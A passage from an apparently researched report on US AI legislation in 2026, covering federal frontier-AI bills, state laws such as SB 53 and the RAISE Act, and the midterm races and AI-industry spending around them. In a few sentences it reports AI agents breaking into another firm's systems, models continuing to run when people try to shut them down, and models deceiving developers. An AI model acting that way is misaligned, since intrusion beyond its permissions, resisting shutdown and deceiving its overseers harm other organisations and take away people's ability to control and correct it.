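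Roll Call's account of the June draft mentions no such emergency power. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the disclosure may have persuaded the sponsors to add one, or at least made it easier to defend. The rest of the bill was too far along by then for the incident to have changed it much. Roll Call described the June draft as "long-expected", so Obernolte and Trahan probably began writing it before Mythos appeared in April.

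The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. It would stop states from putting new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). States could still protect children and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. But such duties on developers are the core of the state frontier laws, including the bill Fiefia wants to bring back in Utah. At a debate on 1 December, he objected to a three-year preemption provision in the bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

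Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued at the same event that conflicting state rules hurt small firms most and may drive some services out of a state. This is a good argument about privacy or age checks, where thousands of small firms have to comply, but a much weaker one about rules that apply to a few companies training models above 10²⁶ operations. His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in the use of AI.

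The argument turned against the industry in November, after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep any rule more protective than federal law. It would also require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

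A floor is much better for catastrophic-risk policy in the states, though someone would still have to decide whether a state rule is "more protective" or just different. It also removes most of what the industry wanted from the deal. Trahan would be relying on Democratic votes and public alarm to replace the companies' support. Those could get the bill through the House but will not help much with Trump.

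### Nineteen days in September

The Senate's most serious attempt at a bill involved the majority leader, John Thune, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that theirs was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and that they might introduce it within a week. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

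Those risks are close to the ones in S. 5616, and some of the provisions were similar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes proposals that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a way for the government to block a dangerous model and for the company to challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

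A day after Gold's earlier report, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone, and by 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election and that he was "frustrated by that".

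The resignation that month of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, "jolted" lawmakers, in Gold's words, and clearly gave the bill urgency. But it doesn't account for the whole effort. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft within days, so someone had written one before he resigned. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the bill "revived", and Thune and Klobuchar had already sponsored a broader AI bill together in 2023. Cruz's involvement is harder to explain without the resignation, because he had been one of the Senate's leading opponents of AI regulation.

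### Sanders, Khanna and the wish to stop

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. Neither took part in Washington's discussion of extreme risk in 2024.

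The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem. According to Crowell & Moring, the signs it lists include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Models did some of these things in 2026. If one sign were enough, the ban might already cover products on sale. If a model had to show all of them, a company could dispute each one. The list also closely matches that summer's incidents, which is good evidence that they prompted the bill.

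Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, plans his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Company employees who released unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face prosecution. In September, he responded to the warnings by outlining an early version that included certification of new models and a new federal agency.

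Other members wrote shorter bills on particular dangers. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order them to use it in a catastrophe. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced a bill on standards for controlling AI agents.

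### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Risks covered | Main duty or power | Agency | Effect on state laws | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Test before release; government can prohibit it | New office in Commerce | No preemption clause | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Weapons, loss of control and broader harms | Take part in federal testing before release | Energy | None reported | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat |
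| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Safety plan, outside checks and incident reports | CAISI, in Commerce | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Audits and incident reports; government can suspend work | New under secretary in Commerce | Blocks new duties in three areas; Trahan's rewrite would spare stronger laws | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat |
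| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks, September 2026 | Biological and nuclear, in Cruz's description | Prove reasonable precautions; government audits | Commerce, with a role for the courts | Would block laws on some of the same risks | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced development | New agency | None reported | 1 independent, 1 Democrat |
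| Khanna's planned bill | Recursive self-improvement and mass killing | No such models until safeguards exist; prosecutions | New agency, in his September plan | None reported | 1 Democrat |

S. 5616 has no preemption clause because there was hardly anything to preempt in December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Once California, New York and other states had passed frontier AI laws, a federal bill became valuable to companies because it could override them. This gave Republicans such as Obernolte a reason to write safety rules, one that Romney's Republican colleagues never had.

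The FRONTIER Act looks most like Romney's bill, S. 5616. Both have the 10²⁶ threshold, an under secretary of commerce for AI and a power to stop a dangerous model. These similarities would be consistent with Obernolte's or Trahan's staff having worked from S. 5616, but there are simpler explanations. Biden's order used the threshold before Romney did, and California uses it too. Commerce already housed the government's testing institute, and Congress usually gives an office rank by making its head an under secretary. Nobody involved appears to have credited Romney's group, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on outside auditors, incident reports and large developers have no equivalent in his bill.

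Some people from the discussions of 2023 and 2024 did carry on, chiefly Hawley and Blumenthal. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, when his legislation concerned nuclear launch decisions, and by 2026 he was writing rules for frontier developers. Sara Jacobs, who had worked with him on the nuclear clause, released an outline of another proposal in November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Jacobs had all been interested before the incidents, and afterwards three of them turned to broader or stronger measures or pressed harder for the ones they had. The incidents seem to have had the most effect on people who already knew the subject.

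Sanders, Casar and Gottheimer are better examples of members whose interest came from the incidents, as far as the dates and their own explanations show. Obernolte and Trahan fit neither description well. They responded mainly to state laws, which existed because of state champions outside Congress, such as Wiener.

### What Congress has to start again

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Every bill introduced in 2025 and 2026 will expire on 3 January 2027, as S. 5616 did two years earlier.

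Members broadly agree on the policy options. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and kill switches among the leading ideas. Members have not agreed on which of these to pass, whether to override state laws, or which committee should be in charge. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a special Senate committee on AI, partly because of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Cruz told reporters that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, and some incoming Democratic chairs in the House also object to their committees losing authority over AI.

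Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Reuters reported in September that Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law probably needs either his consent or many Republicans to vote against him. Cruz says he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential", citing public concern and the spread of state laws. Export controls on AI chips have a better chance of passing before January, because the leaders of both parties in the House want them in the annual defence bill.

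The bills also have more supporters than Romney's did. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is setting up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members had joined by the end of November. They want it to investigate AI incidents as they happen and explain the causes to Congress. Joining a caucus takes almost no effort, so the size of the membership is better evidence that the subject has become respectable than that members will work hard on it.

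Few of the lead sponsors are leaving. Hawley, Blumenthal, Cruz, Thune and Sanders were not up for election in 2026, and Lieu, Khanna and Trahan all have plans for their bills next year. Obernolte nearly lost in a district that California Democrats had redrawn to be safely Republican. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (2026) put his lead at a few thousand votes. He will return in the minority, as one of only four California Republicans, so he will be less able to insist on preemption. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee.

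Klobuchar's departure is the important one. She was elected governor of Minnesota in November and will leave the Senate in the middle of her term, so the only negotiation that had included the Republican leader will lose its Democratic negotiator. Unlike Romney, she may be able to choose her successor, because Minnesota's governor fills vacant Senate seats. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint U.S. Senate successor* reports that she intends to make the appointment herself after taking office. She could pick someone who wants to continue the talks with Cruz and Thune, but she has not named anyone. Her appointee will face a special election in November 2027.

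## State lawmakers who ran for Congress in 2026

Three state lawmakers with records on AI ran for Congress in 2026. Scott Wiener, whose state law was the source of most of the numbers in the leading House bill on frontier AI, will join the House in January 2027. Manny Rutinel of Colorado also won his race. Alex Bores of New York lost a primary that attracted more AI money than any other contest that spring.

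| Lawmaker | AI measure closest to catastrophic risk | Fate of the measure | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, California | SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | 11th district | Won, about 55% to 44% in a partial count |
| Alex Bores, New York | RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Democratic primary, 12th district | Lost, about 39% to 35% |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | Whistleblower bill, HB25-1212 | Died in May 2025 | 8th district | Won, about 56% to 41% |

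### Wiener's second attempt

SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, the bill Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Wiener dropped the requirements that companies be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener built the new bill around their preference for transparency. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. They cannot punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for companies of their size.

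Wiener announced his run for the House in October 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted that he had passed more than 100 state laws on a wide range of subjects, and that his real opponents in heavily Democratic San Francisco would be other Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, retiring from the seat after almost forty years, endorsed Connie Chan, a city supervisor. Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. She expected the final margin to be narrower.

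Wiener is a prolific legislator who wrote the country's best-known law on frontier AI, but his election is weak evidence that San Francisco voters supported catastrophic-risk policy. In the victory statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), he listed housing, health care, clean energy and public transport before AI, and said that people, not corporations, should make the decisions about AI. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* quotes him promising to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence", again at the end of a list.

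### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a state assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. In CBS News' *Alex Bores discusses his candidacy for Rep. Jerry Nadler's seat*, he described the act as "focused on catastrophic risks", such as building a bioweapon and losing control of AI. He would clearly have qualified for the table of champions if he had sponsored the act by June 2024.

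Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The changes cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). The act is still stricter than SB 53 in places. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates a small office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

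Bores made AI more central to his House campaign than any other candidate did. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, his programme included compulsory reporting, independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI to fund direct payments to the public. He raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, apparently a record for a House candidate.

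Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* gives Lasher 39.1 per cent and Bores 34, while Transformer gives 39 and 35. Both sets of figures date from before all the votes were counted. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11 per cent.

### How much of Rutinel's record concerns catastrophe

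An early November syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit calls Rutinel and Wiener "architects of two of the country's most sweeping state-level AI laws", but the two laws are very different. Rutinel was a lead sponsor in the Colorado House of the state's 2024 AI act. The act required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, education and health care, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It did not address weapons or loss of control.

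Companies never had to comply with that act. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and mostly requires notices, explanations and an opportunity for human review, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate's majority leader, sponsored the replacement with three colleagues. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) doesn't list Rutinel among the sponsors.

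He counts as a champion because of a failed bill, HB25-1212, which he and Matt Soper, a Republican, introduced in February 2025. It was meant to protect people who work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the bill would have barred developers from punishing workers for reporting a substantial risk to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. It would also have required developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports and allowed workers to sue over retaliation.

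Rutinel justified the bill with examples that included bioweapons and autonomous cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The bill covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and its sponsors thought about ten companies qualified. Bankers, the state chamber of commerce and the administration of Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, opposed it. The administration's representative warned that AI developers might leave Colorado. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 7 votes to 3, but House leaders kept postponing the next vote, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212* (2025) records it as lost on 8 May.

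Rutinel narrowly meets the definition because he named the risk and sponsored one bill to address it. Most of his reputation on AI rests on a law about a different issue. His bill's main idea, protecting whistleblowers, did become law through SB 53 in California, where many of the people who build frontier models work.

Manny Rutinel's election had little to do with catastrophic AI risk. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. But KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026) reports that the candidates agreed on almost every issue, and that Rutinel's main argument was that a Latino should represent a district where about 40 per cent of residents are Latino. Both accounts could be accurate, since he might have stressed AI more against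 a Republican. In November he beat the incumbent, Gabe Evans, by 15 points in a district that Evans had won by less than one point in 2024, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026).

### The money in New York

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants light federal regulation. It chose Bores as its first target in November 2025 and had opposed no other candidate by the time he lost. Its ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir.

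Its main rival is Public First, a network that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic or people connected with the company. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Public First with former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Other pro-regulation groups also supported Bores, which explains some of the differences between published totals.

| Outside spending in the primary | Amount | Source |
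|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8 million; "more than" $8 million | NDTV Profit; Transformer |
| Public First's network, for Bores | $15 million; more than $13 million | NDTV Profit; Transformer |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, for Bores | $3.3 million | Transformer |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and safety advocates, for Bores | $2.5 million | Transformer |
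| All pro-regulation groups, for Bores | More than $19 million | Transformer |
| Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | At least $10 million | Transformer |

The two figures for Public First may differ because Transformer published its total the day after the vote and NDTV Profit had several more months of disclosures. The larger figure would bring the pro-regulation total to about $21 million.

Safety groups outspent the AI industry's groups by more than two to one, but outside spending was close to even when Bloomberg's money is included. Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put more into the race than Leading the Future did. His money brings the total spent for Lasher or against Bores to at least $18 million, compared with $19 million to $21 million for Bores. Bloomberg had no known disagreement with Bores over AI, but advertisements have much the same effect whatever the donor's motive.

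### An example to others, or an ordinary defeat

Leading the Future seems to have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to keep Assemblyman Bores out of Congress. The crypto industry had shown how to do this in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Brown lost, and other candidates noticed. Janssen's article, published on the day of the New York primary, discusses the attack on Bores as a similar warning. A state legislator considering an AI bill and a later run for Congress now knows that the bill could bring $8 million in hostile advertising.

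A more ordinary explanation for Bores's loss is that Lasher had the support of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg in a district where the party establishment has a lot of influence. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent on the eve of the vote. An April poll had him nine points behind, and he lost by four or five. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had already argued that the industry's attack was helping Bores, who had been far behind in a crowded field before it began.

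The polls and the betting odds fit the second explanation better, though they can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the $19 million or more spent to support him. Perhaps Bores would have won if he had received that support without being attacked. But safety groups gave as much as they did largely because Leading the Future had attacked him, so he probably wouldn't have received as much without the attacks.

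If other politicians think the industry beat Bores, some will avoid the subject even if that explanation is wrong, and there will be no evidence of the bills they would have written. Later events suggest his defeat was not a very effective warning. Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Rutinel won his primary a week after Bores lost. Members of Congress introduced several bills on frontier AI in July. Even Sherrod Brown, the crypto industry's cautionary example, won a Senate seat in November after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

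The timing of New York's primary also makes it harder to draw lessons from the result. The vote took place several weeks before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A candidate who warned in June about losing control of AI had to describe the risk hypothetically, without the real example he could have cited by September.

In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either set of AI donors, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centres. The district will probably still get a congressman who votes for AI regulation. Bores's defeat matters mainly because he would have been one of the few members of Congress who understand frontier models well enough to write the technical parts of such a law.

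### Why the win rates say little

By early November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59 per cent), according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own figures, more than $63 million. At first glance, the industry seems to have bought far more victories for less money.

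But a network can raise its win rate as high as it likes by backing people who are going to win anyway. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, and a lot of them had little record on AI. To find out what the money achieved, one would have to compare the wins with the number expected without it:

effect = actual wins − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here each p is one candidate's chance of winning without the network's help. Nobody knows these chances, so the figures used here are invented. If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance and the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance, they would be expected to win 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2 races without help, almost exactly the number they did win. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 60 per cent chance, they would be expected to win 10.2. Both records are consistent with the money having had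 no effect on the results.

Counting each race equally also hides where the money went. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its total on Bores, who appears in its record as one loss out of seven. Miller and colleagues found that both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly by the general election, when most of the seats at issue were safe. The primaries are where their money could have mattered, but the evidence there is limited to a handful of races. Public First put more than $1.6 million behind Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She narrowly survived a challenge from the left, and the money might have made the difference. A group close to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, to support a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost.

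Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Donors to safe candidates are usually paying for access, which could still be valuable when they want to stop or soften a bill.

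### Who is left in the state capitals

New York has the clearest succession. Bores's time in the Assembly ends just as the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies often press hardest for changes when they first have to comply. But Gounardes wrote the act with Bores, so the state Senate has a sponsor who knows the text, and the new oversight office will have a legal duty to apply it.

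No other California legislator is nearly as closely associated with AI catastrophic risk as Wiener. His state Senate term was due to run until 2028, so voters will have to choose a replacement in a special election. Wiener, who wrote the law, and Newsom, who signed it, will both leave office in January, Newsom because of term limits.

In Colorado, Rodriguez has led the legislature's work on AI, but his concern is discrimination. Soper and Lisa Cutter, who sponsored the whistleblower bill in the state Senate, are better placed to revive it, but neither has Rutinel's public profile on AI. Unlike the other state champions, Utah's Doug Fiefia sought promotion within his own legislature and plans to try again with his bill.

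The federal government can challenge these laws in court, and state legislators can rewrite them. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI rules on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. State attorneys general defend the laws in such cases, so losing a sponsor matters little. Sponsors matter much more when legislators want to change a law. Colorado legislators rewrote the 2024 act before any court had ruled on it, and legislators might do the same to a frontier law whose sponsor had left for Congress.

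California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown that enforcement doesn't depend on the lawmaker who wrote the law. On 15 November he sued OpenAI over that year's cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. California had laws against misleading the public long before Wiener's SB 53, so the suit is better evidence that the state is willing to act than that SB 53 made the suit possible.

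SB 53 probably needs amending as well as defending. It treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, and some of the 2026 break-ins might fall under it. But a company could argue that it doesn't have to report a model that got into another firm's computers and hurt nobody. Wiener would have been the natural person to close this gap, but someone else in Sacramento will now have to take it up.

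### What a majority of 260 can do

Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, the most they have held since 1993. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reported the total on 3 December, after a recount in Minnesota confirmed a Democratic win by just over 300 votes. Republicans are favoured in the two Louisiana runoffs on 12 December, and winning both would give them 175 seats. In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats, a gain of nine according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

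AI was a campaign issue but probably did not have a large effect on the result. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and Miller and colleagues describe the election as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their choice for Congress. These findings are compatible because people can dislike AI and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. Cato also reports that 55 per cent of Ohio voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Much of that was opposition to data centres, which is distinct from concern about catastrophic risk and could fade when construction slows.

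From 3 January 2027 the majority will decide which bills reach the floor. What it can do alone depends on the stage.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

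Before the election Trump said he would "veto everything" a Democratic Congress sent him. He has since suggested that he might work with Democrats on health care, but he hasn't made a similar offer on AI. Wiener and Rutinel could therefore help the House pass a strong frontier bill that never becomes law. They will also lack seniority among the 260 House Democrats. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that the party's plans for its first hundred days concentrate on the cost of living and oversight of the administration.

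Congress can investigate without Republican votes or the president's signature. House committees can call AI executives to testify and subpoena documents about the 2026 incidents, and Ed Markey has promised that the Senate will also send plenty of subpoenas. A new member on a relevant committee can ask questions on the first day. Wiener knows from SB 53 what companies must disclose in California, so he would be unusually good at noticing what they leave out.

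The newcomers may have the most effect on the law by stopping a bill. A law that overrides the states needs 60 votes in the Senate and must also pass a House that Democrats now control by a wide margin. If Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act or a successor, Wiener can urge colleagues whose votes the bill will need not to weaken SB 53, which he wrote. The Cato Institute expects divided government to stall federal legislation and shift more AI lawmaking to the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. In that case, Wiener and Rutinel will have left the legislatures most likely to pass the next AI laws, and their most useful work in Washington may be protecting the laws those legislatures pass.
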